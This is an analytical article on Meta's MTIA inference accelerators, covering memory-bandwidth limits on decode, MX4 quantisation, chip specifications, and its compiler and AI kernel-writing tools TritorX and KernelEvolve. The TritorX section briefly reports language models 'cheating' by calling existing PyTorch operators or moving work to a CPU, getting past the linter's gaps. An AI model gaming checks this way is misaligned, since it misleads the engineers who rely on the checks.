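In decode, the phase that produces an answer token by token, each step must read all of the model's parameters and the user's key-value cache, as *TileLens* (2026) explains. If the parameters take up W bytes, the cache takes up K bytes, and the memory bandwidth is B bytes per second, a step takes at least (W + K)/B seconds, so a single user gets at most B/(W + K) tokens per second.

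A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 37 GB in MX4 (70 billion × 4.25 bits / 8 bits per byte). If it uses all its parameters for every token, and ignoring the cache, the limit is about 247 tokens per second on an MTIA 400, 495 on an MTIA 450 and 742 on an MTIA 500. In BF16, the same model takes up 140 GB and the limits fall to 66, 131 and 197. An MTIA 400 with four-bit parameters could therefore generate tokens faster than an MTIA 500 with 16-bit ones.

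Real systems can fall far short of these limits, especially with fast memory. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B model and a context of 2,048 tokens, the L4 reached about 81% of its theoretical speed. The H100, which has eleven times the L4's bandwidth, reached only 27% of its own.

Chen blames the time the CPU needs to launch each of the many small programs in a layer. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it made decode 1.26 times as fast on the H100 and 1.03 times as fast on the L4. This only partly supports the explanation, because the H100 still reached just a third of its limit.

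Any fixed delay would also reduce the benefit of Meta's faster memory. If every token took an extra millisecond, the 70-billion-parameter model would run at 198, 331 and 426 tokens per second on the three chips. Doubling the bandwidth from the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 450 would then raise the speed by only two-thirds.

### What batching changes

With n users in a batch, the chip reads the parameters (W bytes) once per step but each user's cache (K bytes) separately. At a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second, a step therefore takes at least (W + nK)/B seconds and produces n tokens.

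Suppose each of the model's 80 layers stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token. In BF16, one token takes up 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens 3.3 GB. The table gives the resulting upper limits, with the parameters still in MX4.

| Users | Data read per step (GB) | MTIA 400 (tokens/s per user) | MTIA 450 (tokens/s per user) | MTIA 500 (tokens/s per user) | MTIA 450, all users (tokens/s) |
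|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 227 | 455 | 682 | 455 |
| 10 | 70 | 132 | 263 | 395 | 2,630 |
| 50 | 201 | 46 | 92 | 137 | 4,580 |
| 76 | 286 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 4,890 |

Serving 76 users together raises the MTIA 450's total output almost elevenfold, but going from 50 users to 76 adds only 7%, because at 76 users the caches make up 87% of the data the chip reads. Memory bandwidth is still the limit, since the arithmetic for 76 users requires less than 1 PFLOPS.

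The MTIA 400 and 450 have no memory left at 76 users. An MTIA 500 with 512 GB could hold 144 of these conversations, but its total output would be only about 7% higher than with 76. Storing the caches in MX8 would roughly halve their size on any of the chips, which would increase both capacity and speed.

Users' caches can take up more memory than even a very large model. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 670 GB of parameters and needs another 1 GB of cache per user at a context of 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). Three MTIA 450s could hold the model and the caches of 194 users. On a larger group of chips, the caches would exceed the model's size with more than 670 users.

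### Inside an MX4 block

Each of the 32 numbers in an MX4 block has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so its magnitude before multiplication by the block's shared scale can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6.

*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes one way to choose the scale, by dividing the block's largest absolute value by 6 and converting the result to a power of two. If the largest value is 0.17, the division gives 0.0283, and rounding up gives a scale of 1/32, or 0.03125. Six of the block's 32 numbers might come out as follows.

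| Original | Divided by the scale | Nearest MX4 value | Value after decoding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | 5.44 | 6 | 0.1875 | 10% |
| −0.100 | −3.20 | −3 | −0.0938 | 6% |
| 0.060 | 1.92 | 2 | 0.0625 | 4% |
| 0.030 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.0313 | 4% |
| −0.012 | −0.38 | −0.5 | −0.0156 | 30% |
| 0.005 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The block takes 136 bits instead of the 512 it would need in BF16, making it about 3.8 times smaller. The scale also adds little work to a matrix multiplication, because the hardware can multiply 32 pairs of four-bit numbers, add the products and apply the two blocks' scales once at the end. *Quantifying the Effect of HCLs on a Fixed-Microarchitecture MXFP4 Accelerator* (2026) describes a small experimental circuit that adds the products as whole numbers before converting the total to a 32-bit result.

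One unusually large number can cause smaller numbers in its block to round to zero. If the 0.17 in the example were 1.4, the scale would have to rise to 0.25, and every number smaller than 0.0625 in magnitude would become zero, including the 0.06, 0.03, −0.012 and 0.005.

The large number also loses accuracy, because the scale can only be a power of two. In the example, a scale of about 0.0283 would have represented 0.17 without error. *M2XFP* (2026) identifies this as the format's main weakness, because keeping only the largest number of each block in 16 bits removed most of the loss in language-model quality. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) found that errors in blocks with outliers were up to five times the worst error in ordinary blocks.

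Nvidia's rival format, NVFP4, reduces both problems by using blocks of 16 numbers and a scale that is not restricted to powers of two. It needs 4.5 bits per number instead of 4.25. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reported an average accuracy gap of 10% between the two formats and reduced it to under 1% with two scaling techniques.

Software can also prepare a model for four bits by rotating its numbers. Rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which has no outlier. Rotating both lists in a multiplication the same way leaves the result unchanged. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026), rotation in blocks of 32 raised average accuracy by 1.17 points with MXFP4 (MX4's full name) but lowered it by 0.45 points with NVFP4. GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate for each rounding error, added 1.32 points compared with simple rounding.

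These repairs do not transfer reliably between number formats or models. When the same study added NVFP4's second level of scaling to MXFP4, average accuracy usually fell, although scores on a test of school mathematics improved. The best combination of methods also differed between models, even within the Llama family. The study's models included several with one to eight billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well Meta's largest models would work in four bits.

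### What Meta has disclosed about its own formats

Meta supplements the standard formats with its own. It says that the MTIA 400 supports "enhanced versions" of MX8 and MX4, and that the MTIA 450 adds custom data types that preserve model quality and speed up arithmetic while taking up little extra chip area. It promises further changes for the MTIA 500.

Meta has not published the bit width, block size, scale type or accuracy results for the custom inference data types on the MTIA 450 and 500. It is unclear whether the listed MX4 speeds apply to the standard format, the custom types or both.

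The missing details affect the decode limits above, which assume 4.25 bits per parameter. A custom format with finer-grained scaling might need 4.5 bits, as NVFP4 does. The MTIA 450's limit for the 70-billion-parameter model would then fall from 495 to 467 tokens per second. That would be a small loss if the model gave better answers.

### MTIA 450

Meta's March post does not name the MTIA 450's memory type, but the listed bandwidth of 18.4 TB/s suggests HBM4, the generation after the MTIA 400's HBM3E. If the MTIA 450 keeps the MTIA 400's eight stacks, each has to supply 2.3 TB/s. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a maximum of 1.25 TB/s per stack for HBM3E and about 2 TB/s for HBM4. HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack, so running them at the MTIA 400's 9 gigabits per second would give the required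 2.3 TB/s. That rate is slightly faster than the 8 gigabits per second the paper lists for HBM4.

The MTIA 450 does MX4 arithmetic 75% faster than the MTIA 400, but FP8 and BF16 arithmetic only 17% faster. It is therefore six times as fast in MX4 as in BF16, compared with four times for the MTIA 400.

Four-bit multipliers add little area to a chip. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits in its inputs. Counting the leading bit, an MX4 number has two significant bits, the common version of FP8 has four and BF16 has eight, so their multipliers would take up about 4, 16 and 64 units of area. The circuits that add up the products and move the data also need space.

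The extra MX4 speed is meant for the feed-forward parts of mixture-of-experts models. Attention needed a different change because it uses softmax, which turns scores into weights by computing the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Matrix multipliers cannot compute exponentials.

During prefill, when the chip processes the prompt, attention requires about 512 matrix-multiplication operations for each exponential in the softmax, if keys and values have 128 numbers per attention head. To keep pace with matrix multiplication at the MTIA 450's FP8 peak of 7 PFLOPS, the chip would need to compute about 14 trillion exponentials per second. Without faster softmax hardware, the extra multipliers would be idle more of the time.

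FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, reduces memory traffic but adds a few exponentials and multiplications. It processes the tokens in groups, so the chip doesn't have to write the full grid of scores to memory. For each query, it keeps the highest score so far and a running sum of the exponentials of each score minus that highest score. Suppose the first group has scores of 2 and 1. The sum is exp(0) + exp(−1), or about 1.37. If the next group has a score of 4, the program multiplies the old sum by exp(2 − 4) to get 0.19 and adds exp(0), for a total of 1.19. It also multiplies the partial output by exp(2 − 4).

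Meta says new hardware in the MTIA 450 eases the bottlenecks in softmax and FlashAttention, but the company does not give a speedup figure or describe the circuits.

The chip can also mix low-precision formats in one calculation without converting them in software first. For example, a program might keep the parameters in four bits and use eight for the intermediate results, which often contain more outliers. Chen's tests show how much conversion can slow a GPU that was not built for such mixtures. On the L4, reducing Qwen's parameters from 16 bits to four should have made decode almost four times as fast. One common software package cut the time per token only from 62 to 59 milliseconds. Another cut it to 45, and a third, with routines written for that generation of GPU, cut it to 17.

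Meta received 12 MTIA 450 chips from TSMC on 1 September and ran its own models and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026). Performance was within 2–3% of Meta's simulations. This suggests that the chip works as designed, but Meta did not publish the simulated speeds, so outsiders cannot compare them with the limits above. Song, Meta's vice-president of engineering, expected several more months of debugging and optimisation, according to *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* (杨), a Chinese account of the interview behind the Bloomberg report.

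### MTIA 500

The MTIA 500 replaces the two large compute chiplets with four smaller ones arranged two by two. HBM stacks and two network chiplets surround them. A system-on-chip chiplet connects the package to its host CPU and to the network cards that carry traffic between racks.

Smaller dies usually waste less silicon. If defects occurred at random, averaging one per 10 square centimetres, about 45% of hypothetical 8-square-centimetre dies would have none, compared with 67% of dies half that size. Spare processing elements can rescue some defective dies. However, using smaller dies means more data has to cross between chiplets, which takes time and power.

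Memory bandwidth rises by 50% to 27.6 TB/s, and capacity by a third to 384 GB, or by almost 80% if Meta reaches 512 GB. Meta says only that the package has "several" memory stacks. Eight stacks of 48 to 64 GB would match the capacity range, but each would have to supply 3.45 TB/s, far more than the HBM4 listed in Ma and Patterson's table. Sixteen stacks of 24 to 32 GB would need to supply only 1.7 TB/s each but would take up much more room in the package.

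This much bandwidth uses a lot of power. Ma and Patterson estimate that a typical HBM4 stack supplies about 41 GB/s per watt. At that rate, memory would use about 450 of the MTIA 450's 1,400 watts and about 670 of the MTIA 500's 1,700.

The size of the MTIA 500's scale-up domain is less certain. The March table lists 72 chips per domain, the same as for the two chips before it, but ServeTheHome reported in August that the MTIA 500 would focus more on scaling, in line with an industry move to domains of more than 72 chips. Meta may have changed its plan, or the remark may only have described the general trend.

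### Testing the "25 times" claim

Meta advertises 25 times the compute and 4.5 times the memory bandwidth from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500. The compute figure compares MX8 on the MTIA 300 with MX4 on the MTIA 500. It is the product of three gains: eight-bit speed increases by a factor of 5 from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 400 and by a further 1.67 from the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 500, and changing from eight bits to four triples the speed.

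| From MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 | Increase per chip | Increase per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, MX8 to MX4 | 25 times | 11.8 times |
| Compute, MX8 on both | 8.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Compute, BF16 on both | 8.3 times | 3.9 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| HBM capacity | 1.8–2.4 times | 0.8–1.1 times |
| Module power | 2.1 times | – |

The per-watt figures matter because data centres have limited power. With a fixed amount of power for accelerators, replacing MTIA 300s with MTIA 500s would roughly double total memory bandwidth and leave total memory capacity about the same.

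A user waiting for an answer would also see less than a 25-fold gain. In MX8, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 72 GB, and an MTIA 300 could produce at most 84 tokens per second. In MX4, an MTIA 500 could produce at most 742 tokens per second, or 8.8 times as many. With MX8 on both chips, the gain would be 4.5 times, and the smaller format accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. The 25-fold figure could apply only to work limited by arithmetic speed on both chips, such as prefill of a long prompt, and only if four bits were precise enough.

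The bandwidth claim needs no such correction, since the increase from 6.1 to 27.6 TB/s is the same for every number format.

### Operations per byte

The table shows how many operations each chip must perform per byte it reads from HBM to reach its peak arithmetic speed.

| Operations per byte of HBM bandwidth | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 98 | 326 | 190 | 181 |
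| FP8/MX8 | 197 | 652 | 380 | 362 |
| MX4 | none listed | 1,304 | 1,141 | 1,087 |

A lower ratio of compute to memory bandwidth suits decode. From the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 450, this ratio falls by over 40% in BF16 and FP8, but by only an eighth in MX4, because Meta increased four-bit compute almost as much as bandwidth.

Each user in a batch adds two operations per parameter, or about 3.8 per byte in MX4. Ignoring the caches, arithmetic would become the limit at about 346 users on the MTIA 400, 303 on the MTIA 450 and 289 on the MTIA 500. Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches to reach that limit. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, according to Ma and Patterson. If the router picks eight for each token, an expert receives one token in 32 on average. An MTIA 450 system would then need about 9,700 users to reach the limit in those layers, or about 135 per chip across a full rack.

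Batching more users does not increase the number of operations attention performs per byte read from the key-value caches. If eight queries share each stored key and value, attention performs about eight operations per byte in BF16, far fewer than any of the chips can perform per byte read from memory.

### Designing for inference first

GPU makers usually design chips to train very large models and then sell the same chips for inference, which Meta calls less cost-effective. Ma and Patterson of Google similarly write that no GPU or Google TPU had yet been designed solely for language-model inference, and that a giant die with high arithmetic speed does not necessarily perform well in decode. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

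Cost was one of the main reasons Meta chose inference. Song said, according to 杨, that paying about 30% more for a chip that could handle both training and inference would be unacceptable once Meta was building several gigawatts of capacity. Demand is also moving towards decode, as reasoning models write long chains of intermediate tokens before they answer. This should make memory bandwidth more important, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

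Specialising in memory is expensive, however. Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025. Meta saves money on arithmetic its models don't need, but spends part of the savings on HBM.

Faster memory also means the network accounts for more of the total delay. Ma and Patterson argue that network delay matters more than network bandwidth in decode because the messages are small. If eight chips share the 70-billion-parameter model and perform two AllReduce exchanges in each of its 80 layers, each token requires 160 exchanges. Bland and colleagues measured such small exchanges at just under 6 microseconds each on the MTIA 300. At 6 microseconds, the exchanges take 0.96 milliseconds per token, while reading the parameters takes 0.51 milliseconds on MTIA 400s and 0.17 on MTIA 500s. Tripling the memory bandwidth would then make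 single-user decode only about 30% faster. Meta describes these chips as general inference processors and is not targeting the market for extremely fast responses, where this delay would matter most.

The larger risk is that future models will need more arithmetic and less bandwidth. Ma and Patterson give the example of diffusion models, which produce all the tokens of an answer together and refine them over several rounds. This increases only the demand for arithmetic. A less radical change would be for more queries to share each cached key and value. If 128 queries shared them instead of eight, attention would perform about 128 operations per byte in BF16, close to the MTIA 450's 190. For eight-bit work limited by arithmetic, the MTIA 450 is only 17% faster than the MTIA 400 and uses 17% more power.

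Four-bit formats carry a separate risk: a model might give noticeably worse answers in MX4. If Meta had to run it in MX8 instead, the decode limit for a 70-billion-parameter model on an MTIA 450 would fall from 495 to 255 tokens per second, which is still twice the MTIA 400's limit in the same format. In work limited by arithmetic, the MTIA 450 would lose two-thirds of its peak speed and nearly all of its advantage over the MTIA 400.

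## Software: running PyTorch models on MTIA

A PyTorch model is a series of operators, such as matrix multiplication or sorting. To run an operator, a chip needs a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. PyTorch's built-in library, ATen, has more than 540 operators, almost 200 of them in its core set. Nvidia supplies tuned kernels for common operators on its GPUs, but Meta has to provide all the kernels for MTIA.

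*KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one type of hardware. At that rate, 540 kernels would take one person about 20 to 80 years. Meta's models also use many custom operators, including over 200 in its advertising models just for preparing input data, for example by hashing IDs or shortening a user's history.

A single missing kernel can keep a model from running entirely on the accelerator. Accelerator servers have little spare CPU capacity, so Meta may have to run the missing step on separate CPU servers. For one model on MTIA, Liao and colleagues measured a 99th-percentile response time of 97 milliseconds when a separate group of CPU servers prepared the data, and 61 milliseconds when the client prepared the data and contacted the MTIA servers directly. They attribute 10–20 milliseconds to the extra network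 trips. Neither set-up prepared the data on MTIA, so the benefit of adding the missing kernels could be larger or smaller than the 36-millisecond difference.

### From PyTorch to the chip

PyTorch's eager mode runs operators one at a time. In graph mode, software first looks at a larger part of the model and can generate better kernels for it. The process has five steps:

1. *Graph capture.* The PyTorch functions torch.compile and torch.export record the model's operators and the data that passes between them.
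2. *TorchInductor.* This PyTorch compiler combines neighbouring operators and writes kernels for them in Triton.
3. *The Triton compiler for MTIA.* Meta's compiler assigns each operation to a suitable unit in the processing elements. Matrix multiplications go to the dot product engine, for example, and operations that no fixed-function unit supports go to the slower RISC-V cores. It also allocates each element's local memory.
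4. *Device code.* The compiler produces either a low-level code called LLVM IR or readable C++. Clang, a standard compiler, turns this into a program for the RISC-V cores.
5. *The runtime.* This software manages the chip's memory and schedules the kernels along with the exchanges between chips that HCCL handles. Its driver is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and runs as an ordinary program outside the core of the operating system.

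Combining operators, or *fusion*, reduces memory traffic. To compute (x + y)² for two long lists, separate kernels for adding and squaring would read x and y, write the sums, read the sums back and write the squares, which makes five transfers. A fused kernel makes only three because it reads x and y and writes the final result. It would take 40% less time if memory bandwidth were the limit.

### Why a GPU compiler was not enough

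Zhu and colleagues wrote a new Triton compiler for the MTIA 200 because the existing one relied on features of GPUs that MTIA lacks.

A GPU runs a kernel in many threads at once, each working on its own number. MTIA's fixed-function units process whole blocks of data, so the compiler has to find operations in the Triton code that they can carry out. This is difficult for memory access because the chip's fast data-movement hardware can only fetch data in a regular pattern, which the compiler describes with a starting address, dimensions and step sizes. The RISC-V cores have to fetch irregularly arranged data in much smaller pieces.

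Many Triton kernels calculate a separate address for each number, which can hide a regular pattern from the compiler. In a grid with four columns, for example, number x is in row ⌊x/4⌋ and column x mod 4. Meta changed TorchInductor to generate loops over rows and columns instead, so the compiler can recognise the pattern and use the fast hardware.

On-chip memory also needs more planning than it does on a GPU. GPU hardware fills its caches automatically, but on the MTIA 200 the compiler manages each processing element's 384 KB of local memory and 15 circular buffers. If a kernel uses six 32 KB blocks (192 KB in total), the local memory has just enough room for a second copy of each, so the element can load new data while it processes the old. With a seventh block, it could not do this for all of them. TorchInductor therefore estimates a kernel's memory use before deciding how many operators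 to fuse.

Overlapping such tasks is called *software pipelining*. When one group of GPU threads has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another group. MTIA has no hardware scheduler to do this, so the compiler has to arrange the commands to keep all the units busy. It also divides the commands between the element's two cores, since a single core might not issue them fast enough.

The compiler must also share work evenly among the 64 processing elements. In a language model's attention, later tokens take more work because each token is compared with all the earlier ones. Suppose eight tokens take 1 to 8 units of work. If one element gets the first four and another gets the last four, their loads are 10 and 26. If the tokens are assigned in a zigzag, with 1, 4, 5 and 8 going to one element and the rest to the other, each load is 18. Zhu and colleagues found that zigzag assignment made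 one production workload up to 80% faster.

### Triton in production

By the second quarter of 2025, Meta was using Triton kernels on the MTIA 200 in about 60 types of model, three times as many as a quarter earlier. Some of the kernels were written by hand, and TorchInductor generated the others. Together, these kernels made up 50% of the models' layers and 47% of their execution time outside matrix multiplication. The rest of that time went to other kernels, presumably Meta's older ones in C++.

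Zhu and colleagues compared Triton kernels with expert-tuned C++ kernels. For matrix multiplication, Triton reached over 80% of the chip's theoretical limit, about the same as C++. The two also performed similarly in general on 17 less common types of kernel. Triton was much faster in a few cases, mainly because nobody had optimised the C++ version for that use.

Faster kernels don't speed up a whole model by the same amount. When Meta trained a recommendation model on MTIA, the kernels TorchInductor generated were 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced, but the model processed only 4% more queries per second. Even excluding matrix multiplication and layer normalisation, for which Meta kept its handwritten kernels, the generated kernels took up 22% of the time in the parts of the model that ran in graph mode.

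Meta previously developed its own language for MTIA, called KNYFE, which gave programmers direct control of the hardware and matched the speed of C++. It abandoned KNYFE because only the most experienced engineers could use it easily. Triton is sometimes slightly slower, but far more people know it, and Meta can reuse kernels written for GPUs.

### TritorX: learning from error messages

Meta also uses language models to write kernels. These models were trained on a lot of public code for Nvidia's GPUs but almost none for MTIA, because Meta uses the chip only in its own data centres and keeps most of the chip's documentation private. When asked for an MTIA kernel, they tend to write Triton code for a GPU, which may not compile or may give wrong results.

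*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* describes TritorX, a system that gives a language model PyTorch's description of an operator and three examples of working MTIA kernels. The model writes a kernel, and a linter checks it for forbidden functions. TritorX then compiles the kernel and compares its results with a CPU's. If any step fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to 15 times in each of three attempts.

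The model needed three tries to write the log-sigmoid function. The linter rejected the first version because MTIA's Triton lacks the function log1p, and the compiler rejected the second because it used 16-bit numbers where the chip needed 32-bit ones. An operator that rearranges image channels took 14 tries, with compiler errors, wrong results and a crash.

Meta tested TritorX on 568 operators, using over 20,000 tests in total, and counted an operator as covered only if its kernel passed all of its tests.

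| Test | Operators covered |
|---|---|
| One run with CWM, a Meta model for coding | 55.3% |
| One run with GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model | 72.0% |
| All runs combined | 84.7% (481 operators) |
| One run with GPT-OSS on a simulated future chip | 73.1% |

Before the tests, Meta removed 61 operators, including those that produce random numbers and those for complex numbers, which MTIA does not support. The 481 successes are about 76% of the original 629 operators. Both models succeeded on 96% of the operators that change the shape of data, but the rate for those specific to deep learning was only 64% for CWM and 71% for GPT-OSS.

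The linter was partly meant to stop the model from cheating by calling existing PyTorch operators or moving the work to a CPU. Without it, CWM's coverage fell from 55.3% to 48.9%. The rules apparently had gaps, though. In one of the paper's examples, a kernel computes each prediction's error, but the surrounding code calls PyTorch's sum or mean function to combine the errors.

TritorX was designed to produce correct kernels, not necessarily fast ones. Its published kernel for layer normalisation reads one number at a time, which makes poor use of a chip built to process blocks of numbers. TritorX succeeded on 87% of the operators in NanoGPT, a small language model, and on 80–81% of those in three recommendation models, so engineers would still have to supply kernels for the rest.

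TritorX's speed is useful for a new chip. On 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours. TritorX also works with a simulator, so Meta can find gaps in the compiler before the chip exists.

### KernelEvolve: searching for faster kernels

KernelEvolve aims for speed as well as correctness. It can use outside models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, or Meta's own. An engineer specifies an operator, a type of chip and a performance goal, and a language model writes several versions of the kernel. KernelEvolve gives each version a score:

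score = PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time

KernelEvolve scores a kernel by its speedup over PyTorch, so one that takes 0.5 milliseconds instead of PyTorch's 1.5 scores 3. A kernel that gives wrong results scores 0. KernelEvolve measures what slows down the promising versions and prompts the model to improve them. It keeps earlier versions in a search tree, so it can return to one if a later change does not help. In one search on an Nvidia H100, 300 steps produced a kernel more than three times as fast as the first drafts.

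The model lacks knowledge of MTIA, so KernelEvolve gives it relevant documents from an internal collection. If the compiler does not recognise an MTIA function, for example, the model receives the relevant part of the language reference. Other documents explain how to use the chip's lookup tables for non-linear functions, or how to enlarge the circular buffers so that more operations can overlap.

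TritorX's developers had found instead that simple prompts without documentation worked best, partly because MTIA's documentation lagged behind the hardware and software. The two findings can both be right. A long manual in the first prompt may be distracting or out of date, while a few pages about a specific problem can help, particularly with hardware features that a kernel needs only to run fast. Liao and colleagues did not report success rates with and without the documents, so it is unclear how much the documents helped.

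KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 160 operators tested on each of three platforms: Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and a chip the paper calls MTIA v3, evidently the MTIA 300. The operators were relatively simple and the tests differed from TritorX's, so this result doesn't show that KernelEvolve is more reliable than TritorX. KernelEvolve also solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing. Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) says all 250 kernels were also faster than PyTorch's, but the paper reports only that they were correct.

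The table compares the speed of some of the generated kernels with that of PyTorch on the same MTIA chip. A value below 1 means the generated kernel was slower.

| Kernel | MTIA 200 | MTIA 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing IDs with positions in a table | 0.78–4.07 | 0.80–1.36 |
| Sorting quantities into numbered ranges | 2.94–9.25 | 2.31–3.09 |
| One-dimensional convolution | not listed | 6.54 |

The largest speedup on MTIA was 17-fold, for the backward pass of a normalisation step. These speedups depend heavily on how good PyTorch's existing kernels are. The MTIA 200 lacked five of the operators needed to replace the IDs, so PyTorch had to run them on the CPU and took 1.69 milliseconds to replace 10,000 IDs using a table of 10,000 entries. On the MTIA 300 it took only 0.06 milliseconds, which left much less room for improvement. The convolution kernel was 6.54 times as fast as PyTorch's on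 the MTIA 300 but only 2.3 times as fast on the H100, where PyTorch already had well-tuned kernels.

Some kernels work well only for the data sizes KernelEvolve tuned them for. On one input much larger than those sizes, the convolution kernel ran at about half the speed of PyTorch's best version on the H100. Meta therefore checks the input size when the model runs and uses PyTorch's own version where that is faster.

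The gains in production are smaller. Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised training throughput by over 25% for an advertising model on MTIA, but does not say which MTIA generation it used. On Nvidia GPUs, KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput of the Andromeda retrieval engine by over 60%.

### Serving language models with vLLM

A language model also needs software to receive users' requests, group them into batches and manage their key-value caches. Meta uses vLLM, an open-source program that many companies run on GPUs. One of its main features, *continuous batching*, lets a new request take the place of each one that finishes. Suppose a server is generating four answers at once, which need 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. If it waited for the longest to finish before starting new requests, it would use only 1,000 of the 1,600 available token slots. Continuous batching can fill the other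 600 with new requests.

vLLM used to contain separate code for each type of hardware, including components for attention and for running the model. This became hard to maintain as the number of chips grew, so vLLM's developers teamed up with engineers working on Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips, to create a plugin system that keeps hardware-specific code in a separate package.

Meta's MTIA plugin for vLLM replaces important operators, such as FlashAttention and fused layer normalisation, with kernels for Meta's own chips. It also connects vLLM to Meta's compiler through torch.compile. The rest of vLLM, including continuous batching and the option to run prefill and decode on separate chips, needs little or no work from Meta.

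Other companies with unusual chips have taken the same approach. vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* (2026) describes a plugin for accelerators from Tenstorrent, an AI chip company. Applications send requests in the same format as before, although the plugin needs a special scheduler. The plugin supports Meta's view that vLLM can be adapted to a non-GPU chip, but Meta has not published serving speeds for vLLM on MTIA.

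### Do models need rewriting for MTIA?

Meta says in its March post that "no MTIA-specific rewrites are required to enable models." The evidence mostly supports this for a model's PyTorch code. Meta already runs the same production models on GPUs and MTIA. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether TorchInductor and Triton could handle each combination of operator, data type and shape used in ten internal models. About 94.5% of the combinations passed for inference and 94.7% for training. A model with 200 combinations would still have about 11 failures on average, and Meta would need another kernel for each, such as a handwritten one.

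The statement is less accurate for models that come with their own GPU kernels. When Meta moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA, 11 worked well enough without a rewrite. Of the other five, two calculated memory addresses in a way that kept them from using MTIA's fast data-movement hardware, and one gave results that differed too much from the GPU's. These three needed only small changes, but engineers had to redesign the remaining two for MTIA to make them fast enough.

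Even some portable kernels gave wrong results on MTIA or tried to read from invalid addresses. When they skipped part of a block of data, they relied on the gap being filled with zeros. Some GPU software does this, but MTIA leaves whatever was in memory. Meta's corrected versions also work on GPUs.

The most demanding operations use code written specifically for MTIA. Meta's matrix multiplication kernels rely on additions to Triton that let a program find its position in the grid of processing elements, combine results from several elements and reuse data already in local memory. The vLLM plugin has its own attention kernels. Meta describes the Triton additions as optional. A model can run without them, but Meta's own engineers needed them to match the speed of expert C++ code. Developers who use only standard PyTorch operators don't have to deal with this MTIA-specific code.

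Good performance can also require changes to the model itself. For example, Meta spent eight months working on one recommendation model and its kernels for the MTIA 200. Meta says a kernel optimised for one MTIA generation will underperform on the next, so some of this tuning has to be repeated for new chips.

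## How Meta builds a chip every six months, and what has shipped

Meta began designing the MTIA 300 when recommendation was its main AI workload. By the time the chip entered service in early 2026, demand for generative AI had surged. Meta sees this as a general problem in chip design, because engineers plan for the workloads they expect, but the chip often reaches production two years later, when those workloads may have changed substantially.

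Meta's approach is to release a new chip about every six months, or "every six months or less" according to its newsroom statement. Song acknowledged to CNBC that this pace was unusual for any chip company or team, according to Tech Brew (2026).

### Overlapping designs

Song's team needs two years to develop each chip, so Meta has to keep four designs in progress at once to release one every six months. Counting back two years from Meta's current dates, work on the MTIA 300 would have begun around early 2024 and work on the MTIA 500 around the end of 2025. All four chips would then have been in development at the same time, but only briefly.

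Building a chip every six months takes a lot of engineers. In 2025, after chief executive Mark Zuckerberg grew impatient with the in-house effort, Meta offered $800 million for the South Korean chip start-up FuriosaAI, which refused. Meta then bought Rivos, a Californian start-up, and gained more than 400 employees. Griffin and Ludlow write that the extra staff helped the MTIA team work on several projects at once.

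Releasing chips more often shortens the delay caused by two-year development but does not remove it. Suppose researchers invent a new kind of model at a random time, and Meta can take account of it only in a chip it has not yet started. If Meta starts a new design every two years, the average wait for a suitable chip is 36 months (12 until the next design starts and 24 to develop it). If it starts one every six months, the average wait is 27 months (3 + 24). Being able to make the change halfway through development would cut the wait further, to about 15 months, which saves more time than the more frequent releases do.

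Overlap also limits how much the designers of one chip can learn from the previous one. The MTIA 450's design probably began in the first half of 2025, well before the MTIA 300 entered service, so designers could apply lessons from live use only as late changes. The MTIA 500's designers had more experience with earlier chips to draw on. Meta received its first MTIA 450 chips on 1 September 2026 and expected to finish the MTIA 500's design around mid-October, which left about six weeks to correct any mistake the two shared.

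### Reusing chiplets, racks and networks

Meta says it can make improvements "in months rather than years" because it can upgrade each chiplet separately. This is compatible with Song's two years if changing one chiplet takes months and developing a whole chip takes two years.

Meta has not disclosed which chiplets it carries over from one generation to the next, but the MTIA 300, 400 and 500 each have two network chiplets, apparently with the same total bandwidth, so Meta could have kept much of their design. The compute chiplets have to change each time, because the MTIA 400 added four-bit arithmetic, the MTIA 450 added faster softmax hardware and the MTIA 500 divides its compute among four smaller dies.

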